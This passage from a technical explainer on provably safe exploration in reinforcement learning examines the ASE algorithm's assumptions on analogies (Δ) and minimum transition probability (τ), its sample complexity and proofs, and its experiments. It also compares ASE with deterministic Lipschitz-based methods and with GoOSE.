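By the triangle inequality, the estimate is within ε_T + Δ of the true probabilities for (s,a), because it is within ε_T of the true probabilities for (s̃,ã), and these are within Δ of those for (s,a). If the width at (Q1,back) is 0.05 and Δ is 0.03, the width at (L1,back) is 0.08, even though the agent has never been on the ledge. When several pairs are similar to (s,a), ASE uses the one that gives the smallest total, or the agent's own visits to (s,a) if those give a smaller width.

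The agent can therefore learn about many pairs by sampling one of them well. For comparison, Murali and colleagues prove that their rover finishes exploring within D·|S|·N steps, where D is the length of the longest shortest path between two certified states and N is a number of visits per state. They describe this as a worst case, in which every state needs N visits of its own.

### Why a close estimate is not enough

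A small error in the probabilities can hide a fatal outcome. Suppose "back" from L1 in fact leads home with probability 0.8, to L2 with 0.18 and into the pit with 0.02. The distance from the yard pair is then 0.04, within the allowed Δ of 0.05. Practice in the yard cannot reveal the danger, because (Q1,back) never leads to a pit.

Listing an outcome that cannot happen is also a mistake. If the agent wrongly lists the pit as a possible result of (L1,back), Algorithm 2 keeps it off the ledge forever. Listing a way home that does not exist is worse. Suppose the agent can also wait on L2 and wrongly believes that waiting may lead to L1. The returnable loop then accepts (L2,wait), so the agent could step out, slip to L2 and wait there forever.

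ASE therefore needs the exact support, which the agent cannot learn from finitely many samples without a further assumption. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 visits, and a rarer one could go unseen for longer. So Roderick and colleagues give the agent τ, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. With τ = 0.2, the agent can rule out the 2 per cent chance of falling into the pit. The analogy alone would allow this danger, because it rules out only large differences between the yard and the ledge.

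Lemma 2 in their paper combines the two assumptions. If the width at a pair is below τ/2 and the interval contains the true transition probabilities, then all the transition probabilities that the agent still considers possible have the same support as the true ones. Any two of these candidates are each within τ/2 of the estimate, so they are less than τ apart. But if a state were possible under one and impossible under the other, they would differ by at least τ at that state alone. All the candidates, including the true probabilities, must therefore have the same support.

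Suppose the agent has seen (Q1,back) lead to Q0 in 79 per cent of its visits and to Q2 in 21 per cent, and the width at (L1,back) is 0.09. The probability of slipping to L2 is then at least 0.12, so L2 is in the support. The probability of falling into the pit is at most 0.09, and since no probability lies strictly between 0 and 0.2, it must be 0.

### How many samples the ledge takes

The ledge example has seven states. With δ_T = 0.001, the number of visits to a yard pair has to satisfy

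n > 2·[ln 126 + ln 1,000] / (τ/2 − Δ)² ≈ 23.49 / (τ/2 − Δ)².

For τ = 0.2 and Δ = 0, this gives 23.49/0.01, or 2,349 visits. Less exact analogies and smaller values of τ require more:

| Smallest non-zero probability τ | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.03 | Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,349 | 4,794 | 9,396 |
| 0.1 | 9,396 | 58,721 | never enough |
| 0.02 | 234,881 | never enough | never enough |
| 0.01 | 939,523 | never enough | never enough |

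If the analogy is exact, halving τ quadruples the number of visits needed. If the analogy is inexact, the number rises faster, and once Δ reaches τ/2 no number of visits is enough, because practising in the yard reduces ε_T but not Δ.

The agent needs this many visits to each of the three yard pairs. It can try (Q2,back) only about once in ten steps, so with τ = 0.2 it would spend about 23,500 steps in the yard if Δ = 0 and about 94,000 if Δ = 0.05. Reducing δ_T from one in a thousand to one in twenty million raises the visits needed per pair only from 2,349 to 4,330. Adding states has a larger effect, since ln(2^|S| − 2) grows in proportion to |S|. With 1,000 states, the agent would need about 140,000 visits per pair even with τ = 0.2 and an exact analogy.

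Most of this practice is unnecessary if the agent only needs to know the support. The minimum τ applies in the yard as well as on the ledge. If an outcome were possible for one of two analogous pairs and its counterpart were impossible for the other, those two probabilities would differ by at least τ. Each pair's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences across the remaining outcomes would also total at least τ. Therefore, if α matches the states one to one, any Δ below 2τ guarantees that the two supports match exactly.

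The agent then only has to see every possible outcome of the yard pair once. If each outcome has a probability of at least 0.2, there are at most five outcomes, and the chance of missing any of them in n visits is at most 5 × 0.8ⁿ. This is below 0.001 after 39 visits. With τ = 0.01, 1,146 visits are enough, compared with 939,523 in the table. ASE also uses its intervals to plan for reward, which requires estimates of the probabilities. But for safety, the assumptions about Δ and τ matter far more than the amount of practice.

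### Unknown transitions without randomness

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues use similarity in a simpler setting in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Taking action a in state s always leads to the same state, f(s,a), which the agent does not know in advance. The agent starts with a set of safe states, S0, and knows a route between any two of them. It also knows two Lipschitz constants, L_s and L_a. Taking the same action in two states a distance d apart leads to results at most L_s·d apart, and taking two actions a distance d apart in the same state leads to results at most L_a·d apart.

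Each transition that the agent observes therefore limits the results of others. If action ã in state s̃ led to x, then f(s,a) must lie within

L_s·d(s,s̃) + L_a·d(a,ã)

of x. The possible results of (s,a) are the states that satisfy this condition for every observation so far. The agent certifies a state if, for some action, all these possible results lie in the current safe set. It repeats the test with the enlarged set until it can add nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that certifying states in this way never adds an unsafe one, because wherever the action leads, the agent already has a way back from there.

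Their first experiment, Muddy Jumper, has a robot on a line. The ground is firm from −3 to 3, which is S0. Beyond that it gets muddier, which shortens the robot's jumps, until at 9 units from the centre the robot cannot move at all. The robot can jump up to 12 units in either direction, and the constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1.

Suppose the robot has seen that a jump of −3 from position 3 lands on 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0. That whole range is firm ground, so the robot can certify position 4 without having been there. The jump would in fact land on 1.5. If the robot has also seen the mirror-image jump from −3, it can certify −4 as well. It can then count anywhere from −4 to 4 as a safe landing, which certifies positions up to 4.33. Repeating this step extends the certified positions towards a limit of 4.5. To certify positions further out, the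 robot has to make new observations in the mud.

If the assumptions hold, the guarantee has no failure probability δ, because the robot never infers anything from a sample average. If the constants are too high, the range of possible results widens and the robot explores more slowly, but it stays safe. The same is true in ASE when Δ is too high, though with a high enough Δ the agent cannot certify anything.

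Bıyık and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions. A robot that jumped at random got stuck in the mud after only a few actions. The other three robots took only certified actions. The most efficient of them chose the action it expected to rule out the largest number of possible results per step, counted across all state-action pairs. Another tried to enlarge the safe set as much as possible at each step. It did well at first but later fell behind even the third, which chose certified actions at random.

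The second experiment, Hilly Jumper, showed more clearly how the version that enlarged the safe set fell behind. The robot made jumps of at most 0.3 units on hilly ground, and the largest possible safe set ran from −6.6 to 6.6. This version extended its safe set to −6.2 on one side but only to 1.7 on the other, because it stayed near the boundary it had already reached and was still there after 2,000 actions. None of the methods reached the largest safe set within 600 actions. Random jumping did not end in disaster this time, because the jumps were short and the slopes led back towards the centre.

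Both environments have only one dimension. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to explore the whole boundary of the safe set, and that the number of states on this boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### What randomness adds

In a deterministic environment, a single visit to a state-action pair shows where it leads. With random outcomes, the agent needs many visits and can still be wrong, so the guarantee has to include a failure probability. For this reason, Bıyık and colleagues expect that their method would lose its deterministic guarantee if it were extended to random environments.

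Another difference is that their agent can safely use a list of results that is too long. It requires every result on the list to be safe, so an extra entry can only make it more cautious. ASE's returnable loop, however, needs only one possible next state from which the agent may get back, so an extra entry can make it accept a pair with no way back, as with the action "wait".

The two kinds of list also mean different things. For Bıyık and colleagues, a list contains the results the agent cannot yet rule out, whereas ASE's list contains results known to occur with non-zero probability. Suppose an agent knows only that "back" leads from L1 to either H or L2, and from L2 to L1. If the environment is deterministic, "back" always has the same result from L1. That result may be L2, in which case the agent could go back and forth between L1 and L2 forever, so the method of Bıyık and colleagues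 correctly does not certify L1. If both results are known to have non-zero probability, as on the ledge, the agent eventually gets home by trying again, so ASE correctly accepts the pair.

### Where a trustworthy Δ could come from

A designer might derive Δ from a smoothness condition. If moving one metre changes the transition probabilities by at most 0.05 in total, two positions one metre apart have Δ = 0.05. This replaces many values of Δ with a single constant, but the designer still has to find the constant. Bıyık and colleagues assume that somebody has estimated L_s and L_a beforehand. For Muddy Jumper, they calculated the constants from the simulator's equation, which the robot was not supposed to have. For Hilly Jumper, no finite constant holds everywhere because the slopes get steeper without limit, so they used L_s = 1.4, which is high enough for the positions they sampled.

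Knowledge of the mechanism is a better basis when it is available. A tightrope walker may practise near the ground on a rope of the same material and tension as the real one, so her steps have the same effect on both. But there may be more wind higher up, and Δ has to allow for any such difference. A simulator could also supply the analogy, but the designer would then need to bound how far it differs from reality in states the agent has not visited. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) is about safety in transfer from a simulator to reality.

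The agent cannot check the analogy between yard and ledge from inside the yard. A procedure that calculated Δ from observations in the yard would be equally likely to return a value below 0.4 in both environments, and that value would be wrong in the second. Any method of learning Δ must therefore assume something about how the visited part of the environment relates to the rest.

The agent can, however, test the general rule behind an analogy. If the designer's rule is that "back" works the same way everywhere, the agent can compare two places in the yard. To show that two pairs differ by at most 0.05, it needs two intervals whose widths add up to no more than 0.05. In a seven-state environment with δ_T = 0.001, this takes at least 37,581 visits to each pair, even if the observed frequencies agree perfectly. The test can refute the rule but can't prove that it holds on the ledge.

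Recent research has studied how to learn the smoothness of an unknown function instead of assuming it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studies safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm looks for the best setting of a system while avoiding settings that might be unsafe. Such algorithms usually require an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Earlier work found that the obvious estimate, the norm of a function fitted to the data, is too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Tokmak and colleagues deliberately over-estimate the norm and prove a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. They consider a Lipschitz constant similarly difficult to estimate.

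The estimate uses a scenario approach, which generally draws many random examples, discards some and derives a bound from the rest. The bound holds with high probability for further examples from the same source. Whether it also holds for the real system depends on how closely that system resembles the examples. The method therefore still assumes similarity, but this is a less specific assumption than that a constant is known.

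*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples. In an example with 50 data points, it checks the resulting error bound on a fine grid. An agent confined to its safe set could not run this useful test, because the test requires values from places the agent has not yet shown to be safe.

*ActSafe*, a 2025 algorithm, learns a probabilistic model of the environment and plans pessimistically about safety, so it needs no list of analogies. Its theoretical results still depend on regularity assumptions, which limit in advance how irregular the safety constraints can be.

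A designer can also reduce how much depends on any one analogy. The walker could practise on ropes at one, two and four metres before moving to the real one at eight. At two metres she can compare her steps with what the analogy predicted from one metre, and do the same at four. If wind makes a difference, it may show up before she reaches eight metres, in time for the designer to raise Δ. Her first step on each new rope still depends on an analogy she has not tested at that height.

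## Choosing what to sample when the return path is unknown

If the analogies are exact and the agent knows which yard pairs to practise, it needs about 23,500 steps in the yard to learn the supports of the three ledge pairs. An agent that does not know which ones to practise could practise everything in its safe set.

At 2,349 visits per pair, this brute-force approach would add at least 2.3 million steps for the unrelated warehouse. It would also expand the safe set in all directions, including directions with nothing to gain. Roderick and colleagues therefore designed ASE to sample only pairs that might help prove a particular edge pair safe.

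### Searching outwards from an edge pair

The part of ASE that chooses the samples is Algorithm 4, a breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away before anything two steps away. It uses two thresholds based on τ, the lower bound on non-zero transition probabilities. A pair counts as known if its confidence interval is no wider than τ/2, and a safe pair counts as similar to it if the distance Δ between them is below τ/4. The search runs as follows:

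1. Start with the edge pairs that the agent wants to prove safe.
2. If a pair is not known, put all similar pairs in the safe set on the sampling list.
3. If a pair is known, so is its support. Take every state it can lead to, and line up every action available there for the next distance. Leave out pairs that are already in the safe set, that the search has already examined, or that the agent has marked as unsafe.
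4. After finishing one distance, stop if there is anything on the sampling list. Otherwise go on to the next distance, until there are no pairs left.

The search includes every action at each state because the agent doesn't know which one the return policy would choose. The return path is therefore always among the paths it covers. The search follows that path as long as the pairs on it are known, and at the first unknown pair it lists a safe pair to practise on. Once the agent has practised enough, the unknown pair becomes known and the next search gets at least one step further.

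### The search on the ledge

With τ = 0.2, a ledge pair is known once its interval is no wider than 0.1, and a yard pair is similar if Δ is below 0.05. The only edge pair is (H,out).

| What the agent knows | Pairs at the last distance searched | Pairs put on the sampling list |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the ledge | (H,out) | (Q0,out) |
| (H,out) | (L1,back), (L1,jump) | (Q1,back) |
| (H,out), (L1,back) | (L2,back), (L2,jump) | (Q2,back) |

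The jumps add nothing to the list because no safe pair resembles them. The agent does not know where they lead, so the search cannot continue past them, but it can still continue through "back".

In practice, the agent skips the middle row. Each time it takes (Q0,out) it arrives at Q1, where "back" is the only action, so it collects an average of 1.25 samples of (Q1,back) per trip. When it has its 2,349 samples of (Q0,out), it already has about 2,900 of (Q1,back). It has only about 590 of (Q2,back), and collecting the rest takes about 17,600 more steps. It never samples the warehouse to learn about the ledge, because no pair there resembles one that the search examines.

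The search can still waste effort. Suppose L1 had a third action, "crawl", which doesn't help the agent get home but resembles a pair in the warehouse. The search would list that pair along with (Q1,back), and the agent would have to finish practising it before the search moved on to L2. If the states around the ledge offered enough such actions, the agent might end up sampling the entire warehouse. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the search avoids sampling the whole safe set. Their evidence that it usually avoids this is experimental.

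### Which edge pairs are worth proving safe

A large safe set may have hundreds of edge pairs, most of them irrelevant to the agent's reward. Algorithm 3 selects those that lie on an optimistic plan. The plan comes from model-based interval estimation (MBIE), the unsafe algorithm on which ASE builds. For each pair, the agent assumes the most favourable transition probabilities T† that its confidence intervals allow, and computes

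Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · max_{T†} Σ_{s′} T†(s,a,s′) · max_{a′} Q(s′,a′).

The plan is to take the action with the highest Q in each state. The agent then lists all the pairs it might visit if it followed the plan from its starting state and the favourable probabilities were true. It needs to look only |S| steps ahead to find them, because a shortest route to any state never passes through the same state twice.

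If the whole list lies in the safe set, the agent can carry out the plan. Otherwise, it runs Algorithm 4 on the edge pairs on the list. If that search produces pairs to sample, the agent samples them. If it produces none, the agent marks these edge pairs as unsafe, gives them a reward of minus infinity, and makes a new plan without them.

At the start of the ledge example, the agent knows that (L2,back) has a positive reward but doesn't know where any ledge pair leads. In the most favourable case, (H,out) leads straight to L2 and "back" keeps the agent there, so it collects the reward at every step. This case is wrong, but it directs the agent's attention to (H,out).

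After the agent finishes practicing, Algorithm 2 adds the three ledge pairs to the safe set. The optimistic plan is now to jump from L1, because "jump" is still unknown and might always reach L2, whereas "back" reaches it only about one time in five. Since L1 now belongs to the safe set, (L1,jump) is an edge pair, and Algorithm 4 finds nothing to sample for it. The agent marks it as unsafe and makes another plan that uses only (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back).

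The mark is literally correct here because the jump ends in the pit. In general, it means only that the pair has no safe way back, so an agent would also mark the door of the inescapable flat.

### Alternating between three policies

At every step, the agent follows one of three policies:

- It follows the goal policy, which is the optimistic plan, if the whole plan lies in the safe set and the agent is in a state that belongs to the plan.
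- It follows the explore policy if part of the plan lies outside the safe set. This policy takes the agent to the pairs on the sampling list.
- It follows the switch policy if the whole plan is safe but the agent is somewhere else, usually because it has just been practising. This policy takes the agent back to the plan.

The agent computes its explore and switch policies with artificial rewards: 1 for the state-action pairs it should reach, 0 for other pairs in the safe set, and minus infinity for pairs outside it. Since the safe set is closed, every state in it has an action with a value of at least 0, so the agent never chooses one with a value of minus infinity. All three policies therefore keep the agent inside the safe set.

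In the yard, the last sample of (Q2,back) leaves the agent on Q1. The switch policy takes it through Q0 to H, where the goal policy takes over. From then on the agent keeps walking out onto the ledge and back and earns the reward about once every ten steps.

The agent learns only from its first m visits to each pair, where m is set in advance. After each of these visits, it recomputes its intervals, its safe set and its policies.

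### Why the agent does not get stuck

An agent that alternates in this way could fail by giving up a good edge pair, by having neither a safe plan nor anything to sample, or by never reaching the pairs it is supposed to sample. Roderick and colleagues rule out these failures in Lemmas 9, 10 and 12, assuming the confidence intervals are correct.

Lemma 9 states that Algorithm 4 returns an empty list only if none of the edge pairs it started from is returnable. The lemma assumes that every unproved pair on some way back has a similar pair in the safe set. Suppose an edge pair is returnable. Some pair on the way back must be unknown, since otherwise Algorithm 2 would already have added the whole path to the safe set. The search reaches the first unknown pair because all the pairs before it are known. By the assumption, this pair has a similar safe pair, which the search puts on the list. The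 list is therefore not empty, so the agent never marks a returnable pair as unsafe.

Another lemma shows that the listed pairs are worth sampling. After m visits, a pair's own interval is no wider than τ/4. With Δ below τ/4, the interval it gives a similar pair is then narrower than τ/2, which makes the similar pair known. A pair on the sampling list must therefore have had fewer than m visits. For the ledge, a width of τ/4 takes 9,396 visits at the same failure probability of one in a thousand per interval.

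Lemma 10 shows that Algorithm 3 always finishes with either an entirely safe plan or a non-empty sampling list. A plan that leaves the safe set must do so through an edge pair, because the set is closed under all the transition probabilities that the agent still considers possible. Each time the agent finds nothing to sample, it marks at least one new pair as unsafe, so this can happen at most |S||A| times over its entire run.

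Lemma 12 concerns the journeys. It assumes a time H_com within which the agent can get from any state of a communicating set to any other with probability at least 1/2. An agent following the explore or switch policy will then, with probability at least 1/2, reach either its destination or a pair with fewer than m visits within O(H²/c) steps. Here c is a constant of at most 1/4, and

H = H_com · log(16·H_com/c) / log(1/c).

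The lemma has to allow for insufficiently visited pairs because the agent also plans these journeys optimistically and may be wrong about the route. It can be badly wrong only about pairs it has not visited often enough, so a failed journey gives the agent useful data.

The bounds in the proof are very loose. If H_com is 20 and c is 1/4, then H is about 103 and the proof allows about 236,000 steps for a journey that some policy completes within 20 steps half the time.

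### The bound on poor steps

Theorem 1 combines these results. It proves that ASE meets the Safe-PAC-MDP definition and that the number of its poor steps is at most

O( H · m · |S||A| · ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)) ).

In the theorem, H has to be large enough for planning as well as for travelling, so it is of the order of the larger of H_com·log H_com and ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ). The number of visits m is of the order of

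|S|/ε̃² + ln(|S||A|/ε̃)/ε̃², where ε̃ = min(τ, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H²).

The proof limits the number of poor steps by counting the agent's opportunities to learn. At any moment the agent is acting nearly as well as the best policy in Z_safe, has a reasonable chance of soon visiting a state-action pair with fewer than m visits, or is returning to its plan. There can be at most m|S||A| visits to such pairs, because each pair stops counting after m visits. The agent can return to its plan at most m|S||A| + 1 times, because it leaves the plan only after learning something new. All the poor steps therefore fall within a limited number of stretches, each of limited length.

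By Lemma 9, the agent never marks a returnable pair as unsafe, so its optimistic plan can use every pair that the best policy in Z_safe uses, and the plan's predicted reward is at least as high. If the agent mistakenly marked returnable pairs as unsafe, it would still be safe, but it might settle for a policy that earns less than the best one in Z_safe.

The paper seems to contain two slips on this subject. Definition 3, which defines Safe-PAC-MDP, counts the steps for which

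V^A(p_t) > V^{π*_safe}(p_t) − ε,

where V^A(p_t) is the value of what the algorithm will do after the history p_t, and π*_safe is the best policy in Z_safe. These are the good steps, and a successful agent takes infinitely many of them. The sign should evidently be "<", which is also what the proof bounds. In addition, the theorem has a factor of H where the proof, which allows O(H²/c) steps per journey, appears to give H². The bound is polynomial either way, so ASE still meets the definition.

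The bound is too large to be useful for planning a training run. With H = 103, ε̃ is at most about 0.0001, so m is of the order of hundreds of millions of visits per pair, before counting the number of states. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound. An agent that sampled its whole safe set could satisfy a similar bound.

### Experiments on islands and platforms

The case for the search is therefore empirical. Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two small simulated environments.

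The first is the grid world with islands, where a central island of 7 by 7 cells has a 5 by 5 island on each side, separated from it by a one-cell-wide line of dangerous cells. The agent can move one cell or jump two, and with probability 0.6 it lands to the left or right of its target. The goal is on one of the outer islands. The agent's initial safe set consists of the central island without its corners, and all actions certain to keep it there. The agent may treat the same action in two cells as exactly alike (Δ = 0) if the cells are at most five steps apart.

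The second environment is a platform game with three islands. The first is sand, ice and concrete from left to right, and the other two are all concrete. Jumps are high on concrete, low on sand, and high or low with equal probability on ice. Only a jump from concrete crosses a gap. The agent's actions have no effect while it is in the air, so a bad jump leads to danger only later, when the agent can no longer correct it. The agent treats an action as exactly alike anywhere on the same type of surface, so it can practise in the middle of the concrete before jumping from the edge.

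No earlier algorithm combined provable safety with learning for reward under unknown, random transitions, so Roderick and colleagues built their own safe baselines. They restricted R-MAX and ε-greedy to the current safe set. ε-greedy takes a random action with some probability and otherwise the best one it knows. They also tested "Undirected ASE", which tries to prove all edge pairs safe instead of only those on the optimistic plan. The comparison also included MBIE and the unrestricted versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy. Every method could use the analogies.

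| Method | Unsafe states in the grid world | Unsafe states in the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the unsafe methods are averages. Over five trials in each environment, ASE also took far fewer sub-optimal steps before converging than any other safe method. Undirected ASE differs from ASE only in how it chooses edge pairs, so the gap between the two measures the benefit of following the optimistic plan. In the platform game, ASE explored only the right-hand side of the first island, where the concrete is, while the safe version of R-MAX explored the whole island.

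The experiments support the efficiency claim better than the safety claim. If one run in five ended in disaster, five runs would still all be safe about a third of the time, so confidence in ASE's safety has to come from the proof. The analogies were also exactly true in both environments, which is the easiest case. The grid world has only 149 harmless cells, and both environments are discrete. Roderick and colleagues name continuous states and actions as future work.

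### Aiming at a goal when the moves are known

Two years before ASE, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* introduced GoOSE, an algorithm that directs safe exploration towards a goal. Its setting is easier because each action has a single result, which the agent knows in advance. As in SafeMDP, each state has an unknown safety value q(x), which must not be negative and which the agent measures with noise.

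GoOSE can be added to any existing algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm, which the paper calls an oracle, proposes a state to visit, and GoOSE checks the proposal against two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even in the worst case the data allow, and the optimistic set contains those that might still be safe. The pessimistic set uses the same Lipschitz test as SafeMDP. The optimistic set instead uses the upper end u(z) of the confidence interval and allows a margin ε, so that a state z admits a state x if u(z) − L·d(x,z) − ε ≥ 0. With the interval from the SafeMDP example and ε = 0.1, the optimistic set extends 2.8 metres from z, compared with 0.4 metres for the pessimistic set. Both sets also require a safe path to the state and back.

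If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If it is not in the optimistic set, the oracle has to propose something else. If it is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, the agent ranks the uncertain states by how useful they are for reaching the proposal, for example by the length of the shortest path from each one through the optimistic set. It then picks the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the safe set might certify, and takes that measurement at the most uncertain of the suitable places.

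ASE has a counterpart for each of these parts. Its optimistic plan corresponds to the oracle's proposal, and marking a pair as unsafe corresponds to dropping a state from the optimistic set. GoOSE's ranking serves the same purpose as ASE's breadth-first search, but it is easier to compute because GoOSE can plan a path on a known map, while ASE has to discover the map as it goes.

The guarantee also has the same weakness. GoOSE is safe and complete whatever ranking it uses, but its limit on the number of measurements is the worst-case limit for exploring everything. With a ranking that treats all states alike, the method is equivalent to SafeMDP. The advantage again shows up only in experiments. On 800 random grid worlds, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find a safe path to a given goal. The paper also reports 64 simulated trips on maps of 16 places on Mars,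 in which it compares GoOSE with SEO, an earlier method that learns a cheap policy but does not guarantee to find a path:

| Compared with SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO has a much lower travel cost than GoOSE because it minimises the cost of the route, whereas GoOSE minimises the number of measurements. ASE faces the same choice, since an informative pair may be far away. Its explore policy discounts the reward for reaching a listed pair, so it favours nearby ones, but the search that produces the list does not account for how far the agent has to travel.

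Later methods apply the idea in other settings. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* has the agent choose a goal among the places it might still be able to reach and return from. If the goal is not yet provably safe, the agent measures at the provably safe location closest to it. The agent stops exploring as soon as it has achieved its objective. Shinde and colleagues extend GoOSE to actions with random results. Their robot knows the probabilities of those results and has to learn only which states are safe, so it can calculate the possible ways back instead of searching for them through unknown pairs.

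*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* is closer to ASE because the agent has to learn the dynamics themselves. While following its safe policies, the agent takes measurements wherever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A theorem guarantees that under this rule the agent learns as much about the dynamics as it safely can, up to a tolerance, so this part of the method is more like Undirected ASE.

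## Which assumptions the guarantee needs, and what fails without each

However well an agent chooses its samples, it can learn nothing about the ledge if no safe pair resembles the pairs there. ASE's guarantee therefore holds only in some environments. Roderick and colleagues state five assumptions:

1. Initial safe set: the agent starts with a safe, communicating set Z0 that contains its starting state.
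2. Communicating safe set: Z_safe, the set of all returnable pairs, is communicating.
3. Polynomial-time travel: there is a number of steps H_com, at most polynomial in |S| and |A|, such that within any communicating set some policy takes the agent from any state to any other in H_com steps with probability at least 1/2.
4. Minimum transition probability: the agent knows a number τ > 0 such that every transition probability is either 0 or at least τ.
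5. Similarity of return paths: for every safe set Z that contains Z0, and every edge pair of Z that belongs to Z_safe, some return policy leads from that pair back to Z in such a way that every pair outside Z that the agent might use, including the edge pair itself, has an analogue in Z at a distance Δ below τ/4.

The similarity assumption is the most demanding. Its limit is τ/4, or 0.05 for τ = 0.2, which ASE's search also uses to pick out similar pairs. The only edge pair of Z0 is (H,out), and the only way home is to keep choosing "back", so (H,out), (L1,back) and (L2,back) each need a yard pair within 0.05. If L1 also had a ladder leading home, analogues for (H,out) and (L1,ladder) would be enough, because the assumption concerns only one return policy per edge pair.

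The list leaves out the correctness of Δ, which is part of the definition of an analogy. The agent's safety depends on it as much as on anything in the list. The proofs use the conditions as follows:

| Condition | Where the proofs use it | Result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Z0 is safe | starting point of Lemma 3 | the agent may come to harm |
| τ is a true lower bound | Lemma 2 | the agent may come to harm |
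| Δ is a true upper bound | intervals for untried pairs | the agent may come to harm |
| Z_safe is communicating | comparison with the best safe policy | almost nothing changes |
| Travel takes polynomial time | Lemma 12 | learning may take far too long |
| Return paths have analogues | Lemma 9 | the agent may give up safe actions |

### What keeps the agent safe

The agent is safe as long as its current safe set is safe. The proof of this, Lemma 3, needs a safe starting set and the exact support of every pair the agent adds. The supports come from Lemma 2, which depends on τ and, for a pair the agent has never tried, on Δ.

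This argument does not use the assumptions about travel time, return paths or the connectedness of Z_safe. Avoiding danger does not even require Z0 to be communicating.

Suppose the designer declares Δ = 0 for all three ledge pairs, but "back" from L2 actually leads to L1 with probability 0.8 and into the pit with probability 0.2. The corresponding yard pair, (Q2,back), always leads to Q1, so the true distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The agent practises in the yard, concludes that (L2,back) always leads to L1, and adds the whole ledge to its safe set.

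Let d be the probability that an agent on L1 falls before it gets home. To fall, it first has to slip to L2, so

d = 0.2·(0.2 + 0.8d), which gives d = 0.04/0.84 = 1/21.

Each trip is therefore fatal with probability about 4.8 per cent, and the agent falls within 50 trips with probability 1 − (20/21)⁵⁰, or about 91 per cent. After about 23,500 steps of practice, it first sets out for the ledge and falls, on average, 51 steps later. It cannot correct the analogy in time, because the first observation that contradicts it is the fall.

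A wrong τ can be just as dangerous as a wrong Δ, even if Δ is right. In the earlier case, "back" from L1 leads to L2 with probability 0.18 and into the pit with probability 0.02, while "back" from L2 is harmless. A declared Δ of 0.05 is correct, but if the designer wrongly sets τ at 0.2, the agent rules out the pit. Each trip then has a 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 per cent, chance of being fatal, and the chance of dying within 50 trips is 71 per cent.

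The failure probability δ bounds only the chance that the agent draws a misleading sample, so it does not cover either disaster, where the samples are fine but the designer's numbers are wrong. It also does not cover an unsafe pair that the designer puts in Z0 by mistake, because ASE never tests the pairs it starts with.

### What the other assumptions are for

The assumption that Z_safe is communicating has little effect. It only excludes pairs like those on the rooftop. The agent could get down to Z0 from such pairs, but it can never reach them. The designer could delete them from Z_safe, and the rest would be communicating.

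Without the assumption about travel time, the agent stays safe but may take impractically long to learn. Suppose it could reach Q2 only by walking ten cells against the wind in the corridor described earlier. One visit to Q2 would take 177,124 steps on average, so the 2,349 visits it needs would take about 416 million steps. With 20 cells, they would take about 25 trillion. Each extra cell roughly triples the time, so no polynomial in the number of states can bound it.

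The similarity assumption mainly affects how much reward the agent earns. Suppose "back" from L2 is harmless and works just as it does in the yard, but the designer is unsure about the far end of the ledge and can vouch only for Δ = 0.3. The width at (L2,back) then stays above 0.3 however long the agent practises, so the pair never becomes known. The search goes from (H,out) to (L1,back) to (L2,back), finds no safe pair similar to (L2,back), and returns an empty sampling list. The agent therefore marks (H,out) as unsafe and never leaves Z0.

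The agent stays safe but never earns any reward. If the reward for (L2,back) is 1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy in Z_safe is worth about 0.85 from home and at least 0.59 from anywhere in the yard. The agent's policy is worth 0, so at every step it falls short of the best policy by more than the tolerance of ε = 0.5.

In this example, ASE stops even though the designer's numbers would have been enough, since any Δ below 2τ, here 0.4, guarantees that the two supports match. ASE does not use this fact because it tests only the width of the interval. The similarity assumption's limit of 0.05 is eight times stricter than 0.4, so part of the assumption's strength comes from ASE's test.

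A cautious designer will raise Δ and lower τ. Both changes protect the agent but make the similarity assumption harder to satisfy. For example, lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.02 shrinks the distance at which a pair counts as similar from 0.05 to 0.005. An agent with correct but imprecise knowledge is therefore more likely to get stuck at home than to end up in the pit.

### Why the assumption covers every safe set

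The assumption covers every safe set that contains Z0. It is not enough for the agent to have the right analogues by the time it has explored everything else, because ASE can fail if the agent gets the evidence in the wrong order.

In a variant of the tightrope example, the ropes at one, two, four and eight metres all start from the same platform. Each rope resembles only the next lower one, and the reward is at the end of the highest. The walker could master the ropes in order, starting with the lowest. But the step onto the eight-metre rope is an edge pair from the beginning, and nothing in Z0 resembles it. If ASE's optimistic plan leads there first, the search finds nothing to practise, and she marks the step as unsafe. It stays marked even after she has mastered the four-metre rope.

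The assumption could hold if each rope instead started where the previous one ended, because the step onto the eight-metre rope would then become an edge pair only once the four-metre rope was in the safe set. The grid world in ASE's experiments is similar. Analogies there reach five steps, but the far side of an outer island is six steps from the nearest cell of the central island. The agent gets to the far side through nearer cells, which supply the missing analogues once they are in the safe set.

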